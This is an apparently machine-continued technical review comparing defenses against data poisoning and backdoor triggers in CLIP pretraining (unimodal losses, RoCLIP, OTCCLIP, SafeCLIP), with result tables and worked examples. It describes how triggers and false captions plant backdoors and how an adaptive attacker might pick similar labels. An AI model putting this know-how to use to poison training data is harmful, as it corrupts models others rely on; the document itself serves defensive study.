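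Blended's overlay and WaNet's warping cover the whole image, so cropping can't remove them, although blur and color changes may weaken them. The RoCLIP ablation tested augmentation alone only on targeted images and the corner patch, so its 0.33% comes from a trigger that crops hide unusually well.

### Unimodal losses on three million pairs

Bansal and colleagues tested the combined loss on a larger dataset. They used it to pretrain models from scratch on Conceptual Captions, with 1,500 poisoned pairs in three million (0.05%), for 64 epochs:

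| Trigger | Success, image-text loss alone | Success, combined loss | Clean accuracy, image-text loss alone | Clean accuracy, combined loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 99.9% | 90.7% | 19.1% | 16.6% |
| Blended | 99.5% | 99.2% | 18.3% | 18.5% |
| WaNet | 99.2% | 88.4% | 18.8% | 16.9% |
| Label-consistent | 83.6% | 0.01% | 19.3% | 18.5% |

The combined loss failed against the three attacks that use false captions. An attack success rate of 90% is no real improvement on 99.9% for someone who wants to use the model, and clean accuracy fell most with the two triggers that the loss slightly weakened.

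The defense appears to stop the label-consistent attack completely. A plausible reason is that the captions in this attack are true, so the encoder can match the images to them by recognizing the banana and doesn't need the trigger. If unimodal losses improve the recognition of ordinary objects, the trigger becomes less useful. When the caption is false, only the trigger predicts the word "banana", so the image-text loss stays high until the model learns the trigger.

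Later work casts doubt on the 0.01% result, so defenders should not count on it. In *Effective Backdoor Mitigation in Vision-Language Models Depends on the Pre-training Objective* (2023, revised January 2025), Verma, Bhatt and colleagues also pretrained a model with the combined loss on data with a label-consistent backdoor. They then had to repair the model, which reduced its accuracy by 16%. The repair would have been unnecessary if the loss had already blocked the attack.

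Verma and colleagues confirm that the combined loss fails against BadNet. They trained with it on three million pairs, 1,500 of them poisoned, and on six million pairs, 3,000 of them poisoned. The backdoor succeeded more than 99% of the time in both cases. They also took OpenAI's CLIP, already trained on 400 million pairs, and trained it further on the six million. The backdoor then worked 99% of the time with the image-text loss alone and 90% with the combined loss. So the unimodal losses were not an effective defense even when training started from a strong model, although this differs from poison being present throughout pretraining on 400 million pairs.

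Yang and colleagues also tested the combined loss on 100,000 pairs, with 15 poisoned pairs for targeted poisoning and 150 (0.15%) for a backdoor. Targeted success fell from 75% to 25%, but backdoor success was 49% with or without the unimodal losses. Linear-probe accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 62.1% to 67.7%, so the losses did improve the image vectors.

More recent defenses use unimodal losses as one part of a larger method. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment*, combine these losses with caption re-matching and report a 0% success rate for most attacks. They reason that false pairings do not affect the relationships within one modality. This is true of a targeted photo, which is an ordinary image with a wrong caption, but less true of a backdoor. A backdoor's trigger is in the image, so an image-only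 loss trains on it too.

### Why augmented inputs did better

The two tests by Yang and colleagues allow the fairest comparison. Both used 100,000 pairs, and the undefended models had the same accuracy and targeted attack success rate, so the training setup was probably the same. Augmented inputs reduced the backdoor success rate from 42.3% to 0.33%, while the combined loss left it at 49%. One test used 150 poisoned pairs and the other 90, but this made little difference to the undefended model.

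The most likely explanation is that the two methods use the altered image in different losses. With augmented inputs, the image-text loss often pulls a crop without the patch toward the false caption, which teaches the model a false pair without connecting the patch to the label. In the combined loss, the image-text term always receives the original image with the whole patch.

The unimodal term could in principle undo some of this if the altered copy of a triggered image lost its trigger, because the loss would then pull together two versions that a backdoor depends on keeping apart. But Bansal and colleagues used AutoAugment to make the copies. It mainly changes colors and tilts or shears the image, without random crops, so the patch usually survives. The copy and the original then share a patch that hardly any other image in the batch has, so the encoder can lower the unimodal loss by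 detecting it.

The strength of the attack also matters. In the small test of augmented inputs, the model processed poisoned backdoor images 2,700 times (90 images over 30 epochs). In the three-million-pair test, it processed them 96,000 times. Yang and colleagues stopped their main runs at 24 epochs partly because longer training makes a model easier to poison. A modest reduction in exposure can stop an attack that works less than half the time, because it is already close to failing, but an attack that works 99.9% of the time can withstand a much larger reduction.

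A rough calculation suggests that cropping alone should do little against that stronger attack. Verma and colleagues, who followed the CleanCLIP setup, placed the BadNet patch at random positions. With SimCLR's crops, 68% of the exposures would still show at least part of the patch, as if the attacker had poisoned about 1,000 pairs instead of 1,500. Even a patch placed in a corner would leave the equivalent of nearly 400 poisoned pairs. With only 75, the attack succeeded 95% of the time against undefended models trained on the same dataset. At this poison rate, any real protection would therefore have to come from the other augmentations. The published ablation stops at 100,000 pairs, so the 0.33% does not justify relying on augmentation in a larger run.

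### Do unimodal losses gather the triggered images?

Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman (2024) suggest that unimodal losses may even help the attacker. Their paper, *Better Safe than Sorry*, introduced SafeCLIP, a defense that applies the image-text loss only to trusted pairs. They explain that triggered images share a conspicuous feature, so an image-only loss may cluster them. The false captions all name the same label, so a text-only loss clusters those too. The image-text loss then only has to connect one cluster of images with one cluster of captions. If this is right, poisoned pairs would reinforce each other much as thousands of true dog pairs do, and would no longer lag early in training, as they normally do.

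An ablation of SafeCLIP provides some support. Its unimodal losses normally use the most similar example from a changing pool, instead of comparing each image only with its own altered copy. This is meant to keep near-identical poisoned images from clustering tightly. Without the pool, the success rate of targeted poisoning rose from 0% to 12.5% on one million Conceptual Captions pairs, and to 25% on both MSCOCO and Visual Genome. If each test used 16 targets, as in the main experiments, ten of 48 attacks succeeded without the pool, compared with none with it.

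But leaving out the unimodal loss on untrusted pairs gave 12.5% on all three datasets. The ordinary version was at most two targets worse than no unimodal loss, which could easily be chance. The ablation also used targeted poisoning, where the poisoned images are copies of a single photo. Images that share only a trigger might behave differently.

Poisoned models do separate triggered images from clean ones. Huang and colleagues found that general-purpose outlier detection, which requires no knowledge of the attack, identifies backdoored training pairs in CLIP with high accuracy. But the separate cluster observed by Bansal and colleagues formed under the image-text loss alone, so it does not show that a unimodal loss makes matters worse.

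The reported success rates do not show that adding unimodal losses to pretraining on poisoned data increases attack success. Yang and colleagues stated in 2024 that it does, citing their RoCLIP paper, but the results there show targeted poisoning success falling from 75% to 25% with the added losses and backdoor success unchanged at 49%. In the tests by Bansal and colleagues, success fell at least slightly for every trigger. The evidence supports a weaker claim, that unimodal losses do not reliably keep triggered images away from the false caption.

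Unimodal losses can group a triggered photo of a cat with other cats or with other triggered images, because it resembles both. SafeCLIP relies on the first effect. It trains with unimodal losses alone for five epochs before it uses the image-text loss, so that a poisoned photo of a cat moves toward other cats and away from its false caption. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how conspicuous the trigger is, how many images carry it, and whether the image-text loss is already pulling those images toward the same label. One could test this directly by training two models on the same poisoned data, one with unimodal losses and one without, and tracking how similar the triggered images become in each.

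A defender may be able to get the accuracy gain without this risk. Mu and colleagues also trained a version of SLIP whose image-only loss used 15 million images from outside the image-text pairs. Its zero-shot accuracy was 42.7%, compared with 42.8% for the ordinary version. If those images came from a trusted source, the image-only loss would not be applied to triggered images and so could not group them together. This would not stop the attack, because the image-text loss would still train on the poisoned pairs.

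## Replacing each image's caption with a match from a pool

Even with augmented inputs and unimodal losses, the model still trains on every poisoned image paired with its false caption. RoCLIP (Yang et al., 2023) instead pairs each image, in some epochs, with the best-fitting caption from a large random pool. When the model was trained on one million pairs, this stopped a backdoor and most of the targeted attacks. Later tests found that RoCLIP can reduce the model's zero-shot accuracy by more than half. OTCCLIP (2025) matches images and captions part by part to limit this drop.

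### How RoCLIP works

The caption pool is a queue of caption vectors. Yang and colleagues made it 2% as large as the dataset, which is 20,000 captions for one million pairs, and filled it with random captions at the start. Training then proceeds as follows:

1. Augment every image and caption in the batch in the usual ways.
2. In every K-th epoch, compare each augmented image with all the captions in the pool and pick the nearest one.
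3. Train each image on the caption it picked, in place of its own.
4. Add the batch's own captions to the end of the queue and drop the same number of the oldest.
5. In all other epochs, skip the matching and train the augmented images on their own augmented captions with the ordinary image-text loss.

K is 3 by default and 2 for heavy poisoning. The main runs lasted 24 epochs, so K = 3 gives 8 matching epochs and 16 ordinary ones, while K = 2 gives 12 of each. "Nearest" means the smallest distance between vectors, which for vectors of length 1 is the same as the highest cosine similarity.

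If $\tilde I_j$ is the vector of the j-th augmented image and $M_j$ the pool caption it picked, the loss in a matching epoch is

$$L_{\text{RoCLIP}} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{\langle \tilde I_j,M_j\rangle/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} e^{\langle \tilde I_j,M_k\rangle/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{\langle \tilde I_j,M_j\rangle/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} e^{\langle \tilde I_k,M_j\rangle/\tau}}\right]$$

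This is the ordinary image-text loss with $M_j$ in place of the image's own caption. The loss also pushes each image away from the captions matched to the other images in the batch. If two dog photos in a batch are matched to the same caption, the loss pulls each photo toward that caption while also pushing it away, and the probability of either photo's match cannot exceed one half.

With batches of 512 pairs, the pool of 20,000 captions holds only those from the last 39 batches, and an epoch has about 1,950 batches. By the time an image comes up for matching, its own caption, true or false, has almost always left the queue.

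### A deer captioned "truck"

Suppose an attacker pairs a photo of a deer with the caption "a red truck". Every vector has two dimensions to keep the arithmetic simple. The pool holds four captions, not including the photo's own. The last three columns of the table give made-up similarities between the photo and each caption after ordinary epochs have pulled the photo's vector a little, halfway, or most of the way toward trucks.

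| Caption in the pool | Caption vector | Photo at (0.28, 0.96) | Photo at (0.80, 0.60) | Photo at (0.96, 0.28) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a deer in a field" | (0, 1) | **0.96** | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| "a horse by a fence" | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.94 | **0.96** | 0.80 |
| "a truck on a road" | (1, 0) | 0.28 | 0.80 | **0.96** |
| "a bowl of soup" | (−1, 0) | −0.28 | −0.80 | −0.96 |

In the first position, the photo's match is the deer caption, so a matching epoch trains the model on the photo with a true description and undoes some of the attack.

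In the second position, the photo is already closer to the truck caption than to the deer caption, and a zero-shot classifier choosing between the two would label it a truck, as the attacker intends. The horse caption is closer still, so matching pairs the photo with it. That caption is wrong, but training on it moves the photo back toward deer, which shows that an incorrect match can still protect the model. If the pool had lacked the horse caption, matching would have paired the photo with the truck caption (similarity 0.80, against 0.60 for the deer caption), and the matching epoch would have strengthened the attack.

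In the third position, the deer photo's closest match is the truck caption, even with the horse caption in the pool. This truck caption may well come from an unpoisoned photo of a truck. Keeping the attacker's own captions out of the pool would not be enough, because the attacker only needs the deer photo to move toward trucks, and any truck caption will do that.

Matching can also give clean images unsuitable captions, which lowers accuracy. If a dataset of one million pairs includes 50 captions about a rare animal, a pool made from a random 2% of the captions has a 36% chance (0.98^50) of containing none of them. The model then trains on photos of that animal paired with captions about a different one. Even a caption from the right category usually omits details that the original may have described, such as color, number and setting.

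### Do poisoned pairs lag behind clean ones?

RoCLIP depends on the deer photo still being in one of the first two positions when matching begins. Yang and colleagues base this on evidence that poisoned pairs lag early in training, and they checked it in a run with 15 copies of a deer photo paired with truck captions. Most clean images were matched with captions from their original category throughout training, and the poisoned ones were matched with captions from categories other than trucks.

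The argument is somewhat circular. Matching is only useful if the encoders already place deer photos near deer captions, and at the start of training they place them at random. The ordinary epochs teach them to group the two, but also train them on the poisoned pairs. In the published pseudocode, epochs count from 1 and matching happens when the epoch number is divisible by K. With K = 3, the model therefore trains on the false captions for two full epochs before the first match (one with K = 2), so the lag has to last at least that long.

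There is evidence that it often does not. In the SafeCLIP paper, Yang and colleagues found that at a poison rate of 0.01% (100 pairs per million), they could no longer separate poisoned pairs from clean ones by similarity after a single ordinary epoch. The appendix of the RoCLIP paper contains an even more striking result. Yang and colleagues took a model after one epoch, when the separation was largest, and set a similarity threshold that would discard a chosen share of the poisoned pairs. They then counted how many clean pairs fell below the same threshold:

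| Poison rate, one million pairs | Clean pairs lost when removing 75% of the poison | Clean pairs lost when removing 95% of the poison |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005% (50 pairs) | 15.7% | 38.1% |
| 0.01% (100 pairs) | 44.3% | 87.7% |
| 0.1% (1,000 pairs) | 98.3% | 99.6% |
| 0.5% (5,000 pairs) | 95.8% | 97.1% |

If poisoned and clean pairs had the same similarities, removing 75% of the poison would also remove 75% of the clean pairs. At the two lower rates, the loss of clean pairs is smaller than that, so the poisoned pairs do tend to have lower similarity. At the two higher rates, the loss is much larger, because after one epoch the poisoned pairs were more similar than nearly all of the clean ones, the opposite of the premise. This makes sense because 1,000 copies of the same photo with captions about the same label reinforce each other just as true pairs do.

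Yet RoCLIP with K = 2 stopped every targeted attack at 0.1% and 0.5%, so the lag cannot be the whole explanation. Augmentation may slow the poison from the first epoch on. The interruptions themselves may also help, since Yang and colleagues note that an attacker needs the model to train on the poisoned pairs consistently. Or RoCLIP may match the poisoned photo with a caption from a third category, like the horse in the example, even when the photo already fits its false caption well. Recording which captions RoCLIP matches with the poisoned images at these higher rates could help find out, but the published record covers only the run with 15 pairs.

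### Results against attacks

In the main experiment, Yang and colleagues trained on one million pairs from Conceptual Captions with K = 3. They attacked 16 photos with 50 false captions each, a poison rate of 0.005% per target and 0.08% (800 pairs) in total. The targeted attack's success rate fell from 93.75% to 12.5%. They also tested a backdoor with 150 poisoned pairs (0.015%), whose success rate on 300 triggered images fell from 78% to 0%. The trigger was again the patch in the top left corner, which random crops usually hide, so the backdoor result cannot be attributed to the pool alone.

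The defense also worked on three other triggers, although only in runs with 100,000 pairs:

| Trigger | Poisoned pairs | Success, plain CLIP | Success, RoCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blended | 90 (0.09%) | 28.0% | 0.33% |
| WaNet | 256 (0.256%) | 43.4% | 0.67% |
| Label-consistent | 512 (0.512%) | 97.3% | 0% |

The first two attacks were much weaker than in the tests by Bansal and colleagues, where the same kinds of trigger worked more than 99% of the time.

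The label-consistent attack was strong, and the augmentation is more likely than re-matching to have stopped it. The attack's captions are true, so the best match for a banana photo with a trigger should be another banana caption, which would still pair the trigger with the attacker's label.

An attacker who knows about the pool could choose a false label that resembles the target, such as "cat" for a photo of a dog. The poisoned photo would then lie close to the attacker's captions from the start, so RoCLIP could easily match it with one of them. This strategy limits the choice of labels, but that matters little to an attacker who only wants the model to be wrong. Yang and colleagues tested it with 15 poisoned pairs from eight sets of similar categories, including dogs and cats, and footballs and basketballs, and report that RoCLIP remained effective. The test was small, so such attacks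 could still succeed more often than others.

For stronger attacks, Yang and colleagues matched every second epoch instead of every third. When RoCLIP trained on one million pairs, the targeted attack's success rate was 0% at poison rates of 0.01%, 0.05% and 0.5% (100, 512 and 5,000 pairs), and 12.5% at 1% (10,000 pairs). Against plain CLIP, the attack succeeded on every target at all four rates. These rates appear to count the captions for one target. If the 16 targets shared a training run, as in the main experiment, the highest setting would have poisoned 16% of the dataset. Few attackers could place that many pairs, so RoCLIP resisted targeted poisoning by a wide margin in this test.

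### How much the pool adds to augmentation

The ablation on 100,000 pairs that tested augmentation alone also tested the pool alone and the two together:

| | Plain CLIP | Pool alone | Pool and augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted poisoning success | 75% | 0% | 0% |
| Backdoor success | 42.3% | 0.67% | 0% |
| Linear probe, CIFAR-10 | 62.1% | 60.1% | 67.1% |
| Linear probe, CIFAR-100 | 37.4% | 36.5% | 39.6% |

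The pool works without augmentation and lowers accuracy only slightly. But augmentation alone reduced the two attack success rates to 12.5% and 0.33%. Adding the pool to augmentation stopped only one or two more targeted attacks, which could be chance, and lowered linear-probe accuracy by about six points on CIFAR-10 and nine on CIFAR-100.

In this setting, a defender would have little reason to use the pool. The pool may well be necessary against stronger attacks, since augmentation should do less against a trigger that survives cropping or a photo with thousands of false captions. However, Yang and colleagues do not report a run with augmentation alone on one million pairs, so it is unknown how much protection the pool adds at that scale.

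Both attack success rates were 0% whether the pool held 256, 2,048 or 21,845 captions. Linear-probe accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose with pool size, from 34.9% to 39.6% to 41.1%, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a fitting caption. The added computation was negligible at this scale. Compared with augmentation alone, the 2,048-caption pool raised the running time from 537 to 539 seconds and memory use by less than 1%.

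### What re-matching costs in accuracy

Yang and colleagues conclude that RoCLIP with K = 3 does not harm performance. The linear-probe results support this, with average accuracy over ten datasets rising from 48.8% to 54.7%. Average zero-shot accuracy fell slightly, from 10.4% to 9.3%, but these small models did so poorly on several of the datasets even without RoCLIP that their accuracy could hardly fall further. On ImageNet, zero-shot accuracy fell from 9.6% to 6.6%, a relative drop of almost a third.

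One would expect this pattern from the method. Augmentation improves the image vectors, which helps the linear probe. But re-matching replaces exact captions with approximate ones, which weakens the link between images and text that zero-shot classification needs.

Matching more often makes the loss much larger. The SafeCLIP paper reports a rerun of RoCLIP on all three million Conceptual Captions pairs with K = 2. The table compares zero-shot accuracy in the three experiments, with plain CLIP before the arrow and RoCLIP after it. Caltech-101 contains photos of objects and Food-101 contains photos of dishes, each with about 100 classes.

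| Dataset | 1 million pairs, K = 3 | 1 million pairs, K = 2 | 3 million pairs, K = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 9.6% → 6.6% | not reported | 19.4% → 5.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 34.9% → 30.1% | 35.0% → 21.3% | 48.2% → 24.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 7.3% → 9.5% | 7.3% → 7.3% | 18.9% → 6.3% |
| Caltech-101 | 34.9% → 30.4% | 34.9% → 17.0% | 50.8% → 21.9% |
| Food-101 | 7.1% → 6.3% | 7.1% → 3.4% | 13.0% → 5.5% |

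In the rerun, RoCLIP lost an average of 9.7 percentage points of zero-shot accuracy over ten datasets, from 17.6% to 7.9%, and 8.3 points in the linear probe. This does not necessarily contradict the original paper, because the two mostly tested different settings. For targeted poisoning, the rerun used a poison rate of 0.05% (1,500 pairs), ten times the rate per target in the original main experiment if both papers count in the same way. The higher rate is why the rerun needed K = 2. In the original paper's own results with K = 2, zero-shot accuracy on Caltech-101 fell by half.

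Training length explains some of the rest of the gap. In the rerun, plain CLIP trained for 48 epochs and RoCLIP for only 24, because longer training makes RoCLIP easier to poison. The gap therefore reflects the combined effect of re-matching and stopping early. That combined effect is what matters to someone choosing a defense, since the shorter training is part of the method. Still, RoCLIP gained much less from the additional data than plain CLIP did. The same three researchers wrote both papers, and the second presented a successor to RoCLIP, so they had a reason to emphasize RoCLIP's weaknesses, though they also knew best how to run it.

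In the rerun, RoCLIP again protected models trained on Conceptual Captions, where targeted poisoning and four backdoors had 0% success at both one and three million pairs. It did less well on Visual Genome, a smaller dataset for which the researchers made each caption by joining five descriptions of different parts of an image. Targeted poisoning there succeeded on six targets (37.5%) with RoCLIP and ten (62.5%) without it, a difference that could be due to chance. One possible reason is that a caption about five things is a poor match for any other image, so the photos have fewer good alternatives to the attacker's label.

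### Matching part by part

Zhang and colleagues argue that RoCLIP mismatches images because it compares one vector for the whole image with one for the whole caption. Such vectors capture the general subject but can miss a detail that doesn't fit. OTCCLIP, the method they presented at the EMNLP conference in November 2025, also keeps a pool of captions, but it compares vectors for patches of the image with vectors for the caption's words or word parts. It uses optimal transport to combine these comparisons into one score.

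Optimal transport finds the cheapest way to move material from a set of sources to a set of destinations. Here the n image patches are the sources and the m words are the destinations. Patch u has a weight $k_u$ to send, and word v must receive a weight $q_v$. The cost $C_{uv}$ of sending one unit from patch u to word v is 1 minus their similarity. A plan T states how much goes along each route, and the best plan solves

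$$\min_{T}\sum_{u=1}^{n}\sum_{v=1}^{m}T_{uv}C_{uv}\quad\text{with}\quad \sum_{v}T_{uv}=k_u,\quad \sum_{u}T_{uv}=q_v,\quad T_{uv}\ge 0$$

Suppose an image has two patches, a deer and some trees, and the pool contains two captions of two words each. Each patch and each word has a weight of one half. The costs, again invented, are as follows.

| | Caption A: "deer" | Caption A: "trees" | Caption B: "truck" | Caption B: "outdoors" |
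|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deer patch | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Tree patch | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

For caption A, the best plan sends each patch to its own word, with a transport cost of 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.20. For caption B, both patches match "outdoors" better than "truck", but "outdoors" can take only half of the total weight, so one patch has to go to "truck". The best plan sends the deer there, with a transport cost of 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.45. Sending the trees there instead would give 0.55. Caption A is therefore a much better match under optimal transport.

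Averaging the vectors would wrongly favor caption B. The inner product of the average patch and the average word is the average of the four similarities, which is 0.45 for caption A and 0.50 for caption B. A vague word like "outdoors" raises the average because it fits every patch a little, but in optimal transport it cannot make up for a word that fits no patch.

Exact transport is slow to compute, and a batch of 256 images with a pool of 10,000 captions requires 2.56 million comparisons. Zhang and colleagues use Sinkhorn's algorithm, which finds an approximate plan by repeatedly rescaling the rows and columns of a table until they have the required sums. It minimizes the transport cost minus ε times the plan's entropy, so it favors plans that spread the weight over several routes. (The paper prints a plus sign, which would have the opposite effect if its H is the usual entropy.) With ε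 = 0.1, the approximate plan for caption B sends 0.37 instead of 0.50 along each of the two best routes, which raises the transport cost from 0.45 to 0.48.

After the matching, OTCCLIP trains on a sum of three losses:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_c + 2L_{IM} + 0.4L_{SM}$$

The first loss term, $L_c$, is the image-text loss on the matched captions, as in RoCLIP. The second, $L_{IM}$, is the transport cost between each image's patches and the words of its matched caption. It pulls together the patches and words that fit best and gives little weight to the rest, which limits the damage from an imperfect match. The third, $L_{SM}$, applies only every second epoch and uses the transport cost from an image's patches to themselves and from a caption's words to themselves.

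If the vectors have length 1, the third loss would be zero for any image under exact transport, because each patch could send its whole weight to itself. The loss has an effect only because Sinkhorn's approximation spreads some weight to other patches, which pulls the vectors of an image's patches together. It does not seem to matter much in practice. Without it, zero-shot accuracy fell from 41.9% to 40.2% on CIFAR-10 and rose from 10.5% to 10.6% on ImageNet.

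### How OTCCLIP compares

Zhang and colleagues tested OTCCLIP on one million Conceptual Captions pairs, Visual Genome, and MSCOCO, a set of 80,000 captioned photos of everyday scenes. They trained for 32 epochs. The table shows the results on the Conceptual Captions pairs, with accuracy averaged over the same ten datasets as before.

| | Plain CLIP | RoCLIP | SafeCLIP | OTCCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
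| Targeted poisoning | 93.75% | 56.25% | 6.25% | 0% |
| BadNet | 93.3% | 11.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Blended | 99.3% | 23.7% | 5.5% | 0.3% |
| WaNet | 97.4% | 26.3% | 3.4% | 0% |
| Label-consistent | 71.0% | 5.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Zero-shot accuracy | 10.4% | 9.3% | 11.7% | 13.1% |
| Linear-probe accuracy | 48.8% | 54.7% | 51.3% | 56.7% |
| Time per epoch | not reported | 1 h 23 min | 4 h 11 min | 2 h 7 min |

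The poison rate for the backdoors was 0.5% (5,000 pairs). For targeted poisoning, the paper gives 0.05% in one place and 0.5% in another, which would be 500 or 5,000 pairs. On Visual Genome, OTCCLIP stopped all five attacks. On MSCOCO, one targeted attack got through, apparently out of 16, and all four backdoors failed even at a poison rate of 5% (4,000 pairs). SafeCLIP, which applies the image-text loss only to trusted pairs, let through 25% of the targeted attacks and 37% of the Blended test images on MSCOCO.

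OTCCLIP's low attack success rates are convincing for these datasets and triggers. Its advantage in accuracy is less certain, because the accuracy figures for the other three methods exactly match those in the earlier papers and seem to have been taken from them, not from new runs. RoCLIP's accuracy figures, for example, come from a model trained for 24 epochs with K = 3 and only 50 false captions per target, while the attack success rates beside them come from a test with much heavier poisoning. RoCLIP with K = 2 would have had lower zero-shot accuracy, and plain CLIP trained for 32 epochs might have had higher accuracy.

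An ablation avoids this problem because it compares versions of OTCCLIP with each other. When Zhang and colleagues replaced optimal transport with RoCLIP's matching method and kept the other losses, zero-shot accuracy fell from 41.9% to 36.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 10.5% to 8.6% on ImageNet. The success rate of targeted attacks rose from 0% to 12.5%, probably two of 16 targets. The better matches therefore seem to preserve accuracy, and they may also improve security.

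Zhang and colleagues found that 56.25% of targeted attacks (9 of 16) succeeded against RoCLIP, which is hard to reconcile with earlier results. If their poison rate was 0.5%, this contradicts the original paper, which reported 0% success at that rate with K = 2. If it was 0.05%, it contradicts both the original paper and the 2024 rerun, which also reported 0%. The difference is too large to be chance. Training for 32 epochs instead of 24 might explain it, and so might a higher K, which Zhang and colleagues don't state for this comparison. Either way, RoCLIP's protection appears to depend heavily on its settings, so a defender can't assume the published rates will hold without planting test poison in their own run.

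OTCCLIP takes about one and a half times as long per epoch as RoCLIP, and Zhang and colleagues list the added computation as a limitation for very large datasets. In their measurements it takes half as long as SafeCLIP, but this may depend on the implementation, since the SafeCLIP paper reports that a SafeCLIP epoch takes about as long as a plain CLIP epoch and a RoCLIP epoch takes 1.06 times as long as plain CLIP.

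Zhang and colleagues also tested the defense against an attacker who knows about it and adjusts the trigger so that the image fits its false caption better under optimal transport. The attack failed completely on MSCOCO and Visual Genome. They did not report this test for Conceptual Captions, the largest of their datasets.

OTCCLIP does not resolve the circularity in RoCLIP, because its patch and word vectors come from encoders that are still learning from the poisoned data. In its pseudocode, matching starts in the second epoch. *Semantic Shield* (Ishmam and Thomas, 2024) depends less on such encoders by using knowledge from outside the dataset. It has a language model list the visual features that each caption implies, and trains the image encoder to attend less to regions that match none of them.

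## Training only trusted pairs on the image-text loss

RoCLIP and OTCCLIP train on the false captions for at least one epoch before they start replacing them. SafeCLIP (Yang et al., ICML 2024) tries to keep false captions out of the image-text loss almost from the start. It divides the training pairs into a safe set, whose images and captions agree well, and a risky set of the rest. After a short warm-up, it applies the image-text loss only to the safe set. In the original tests, on up to three million pairs, SafeCLIP stopped nearly every attack and had about the same average accuracy as plain CLIP. It works less well when the poisoning is heavy or the false captions fit their images.

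### The procedure

SafeCLIP trains a model from scratch as follows:

1. Train the two encoders separately for five epochs, using only unimodal losses.
2. Train once on all the pairs with the image-text loss, at a learning rate of 0.000005. The learning rate sets how far each update moves the model, and this one is a hundredth of the usual 0.0005.
3. Measure the similarity of every image to its own caption and fit a mixture model to the results. The mixture model gives each pair a probability of belonging to the better-matching group. Pairs above 0.9 form the safe set.
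4. Train for one epoch with the image-text loss on augmented pairs from the safe set, and with unimodal losses on the images and captions of the risky set.
5. Rank the pairs again, enlarge the safe set by 1% of the data, and return to step 4.

SafeCLIP's unimodal losses take their matches from its changing pool of neighbors. If $P_j$ is the image vector in the pool nearest to $I_j$, the loss pulls the altered copy $\tilde I_j$ towards it:

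$$L_{\text{neighbor}} = -\log\frac{e^{\langle P_j,\tilde I_j\rangle/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} e^{\langle P_j,\tilde I_k\rangle/\tau}}$$

The loss for captions has the same form.

The main runs lasted 48 epochs. On one million pairs, the first safe set held 11.4% of the data, so if it grew by 1% of the data per epoch, it would have held a little over half by the end. Because SafeCLIP repeats the ranking every epoch, a pair can drop out of the safe set after entering it.

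### How the mixture model splits the data

A Gaussian mixture model describes a set of numbers as a blend of bell curves. SafeCLIP uses two, one for low similarities and one for high ones. Each curve has a mean μ, a standard deviation σ, and a weight π, which is its share of the pairs. The fitting algorithm, expectation-maximization, alternates between two steps. It calculates how likely each pair is to belong to each curve, then recalculates the curves from those probabilities. For a pair with similarity s, the probability of belonging to the higher curve is

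$$p = \frac{\pi_H\,\mathcal N(s;\mu_H,\sigma_H)}{\pi_H\,\mathcal N(s;\mu_H,\sigma_H)+\pi_L\,\mathcal N(s;\mu_L,\sigma_L)}$$

where $\mathcal N$ is the height of a curve at s.

As an invented example, suppose the lower curve has a mean of 0.10 and a weight of 0.7, the higher one has a mean of 0.40 and a weight of 0.3, and both have a standard deviation of 0.10. A pair with a similarity of 0.35 is half a standard deviation from the higher mean and two and a half from the lower one. The relative heights of the curves at that point are e^(−0.125), or 0.883, and e^(−3.125), or 0.044. Multiplying by the weights gives 0.265 and 0.031, so p is about 0.896. This is just below the threshold, so the pair goes into the risky set. A pair with a similarity of 0.36 has a probability of 0.92 and is safe. With a threshold of 0.5, every pair with a similarity above about 0.28 would be safe.

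This is not the probability that a pair is clean, because the lower curve mostly describes clean pairs whose captions are vague or unusual. At a poison rate of 0.05%, one million pairs include 500 poisoned ones, far too few to produce a separate curve. Without identifying the poisoned pairs, SafeCLIP keeps the best-matching pairs, which protects the model as long as false captions rarely rank among them.

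The technique comes from work on wrong labels. *DivideMix* (2020) fits two curves to the distribution of losses on labeled images and treats the low-loss group as clean. It also trains two networks, each of which divides the data for the other, because a single network tends to confirm its own mistakes. Once a wrong label gets into the clean group, training lowers its loss and it stays there. SafeCLIP sorts pairs with only one model, so a poisoned pair could stay in the safe set for the same reason. Yang and colleagues expect the next ranking to remove such pairs. That seems plausible for a few stray pairs, but less so for a large group that reinforces itself.

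### Why unimodal losses help here

Unimodal losses failed to stop three of four backdoors when training applied the image-text loss to all the data from the first step. SafeCLIP uses unimodal losses earlier and for a different purpose.

In the earlier example, a dog photo is paired with the caption "a ripe banana". During the five unimodal epochs, the photo moves towards other dog photos, and the caption moves towards other captions about bananas. The slow image-text pass then links the image clusters to the caption clusters. The true pairs reinforce each other, but each false pair gets only one small update, which is not enough to pull the photo out of its cluster. The photo's similarity to the banana caption stays low, so the pair ends up in the risky set.

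Before the model has learned a false association, the unimodal losses make low similarity between an image and its caption a usable sign that the caption is false. When Bansal and colleagues trained a model on the combined loss, it still learned the association because no step removed falsely captioned pairs from the image-text loss.

### Results

Yang and colleagues tested the same settings on four datasets. They poisoned 0.05% of the pairs for targeted poisoning and BadNet, and 0.15% for the other backdoors, which were too weak at the lower rate. These rates give 1,500 and 4,500 poisoned pairs in a dataset of three million, and 40 and 120 in MSCOCO, which has 80,000. The table gives the attack success rate for plain CLIP before the arrow and for SafeCLIP after it.

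| Attack | Conceptual Captions, 1 million | Conceptual Captions, 3 million | MSCOCO | Visual Genome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted poisoning | 93.75% → 0% | 93.75% → 0% | 62.5% → 0% | 62.5% → 0% |
| BadNet | 100% → 0% | 100% → 0% | 31.0% → 0% | 1.3% → 0% |
| Blended | 99.3% → 0% | 100% → 0.3% | 95.3% → 2% | 90.3% → 5% |
| WaNet | 96.3% → 0% | 96% → 0% | 7.6% → 0% | 18.6% → 0% |
| Label-consistent | 71.0% → 0% | 58.3% → 0% | 71.6% → 0% | 28.6% → 0% |

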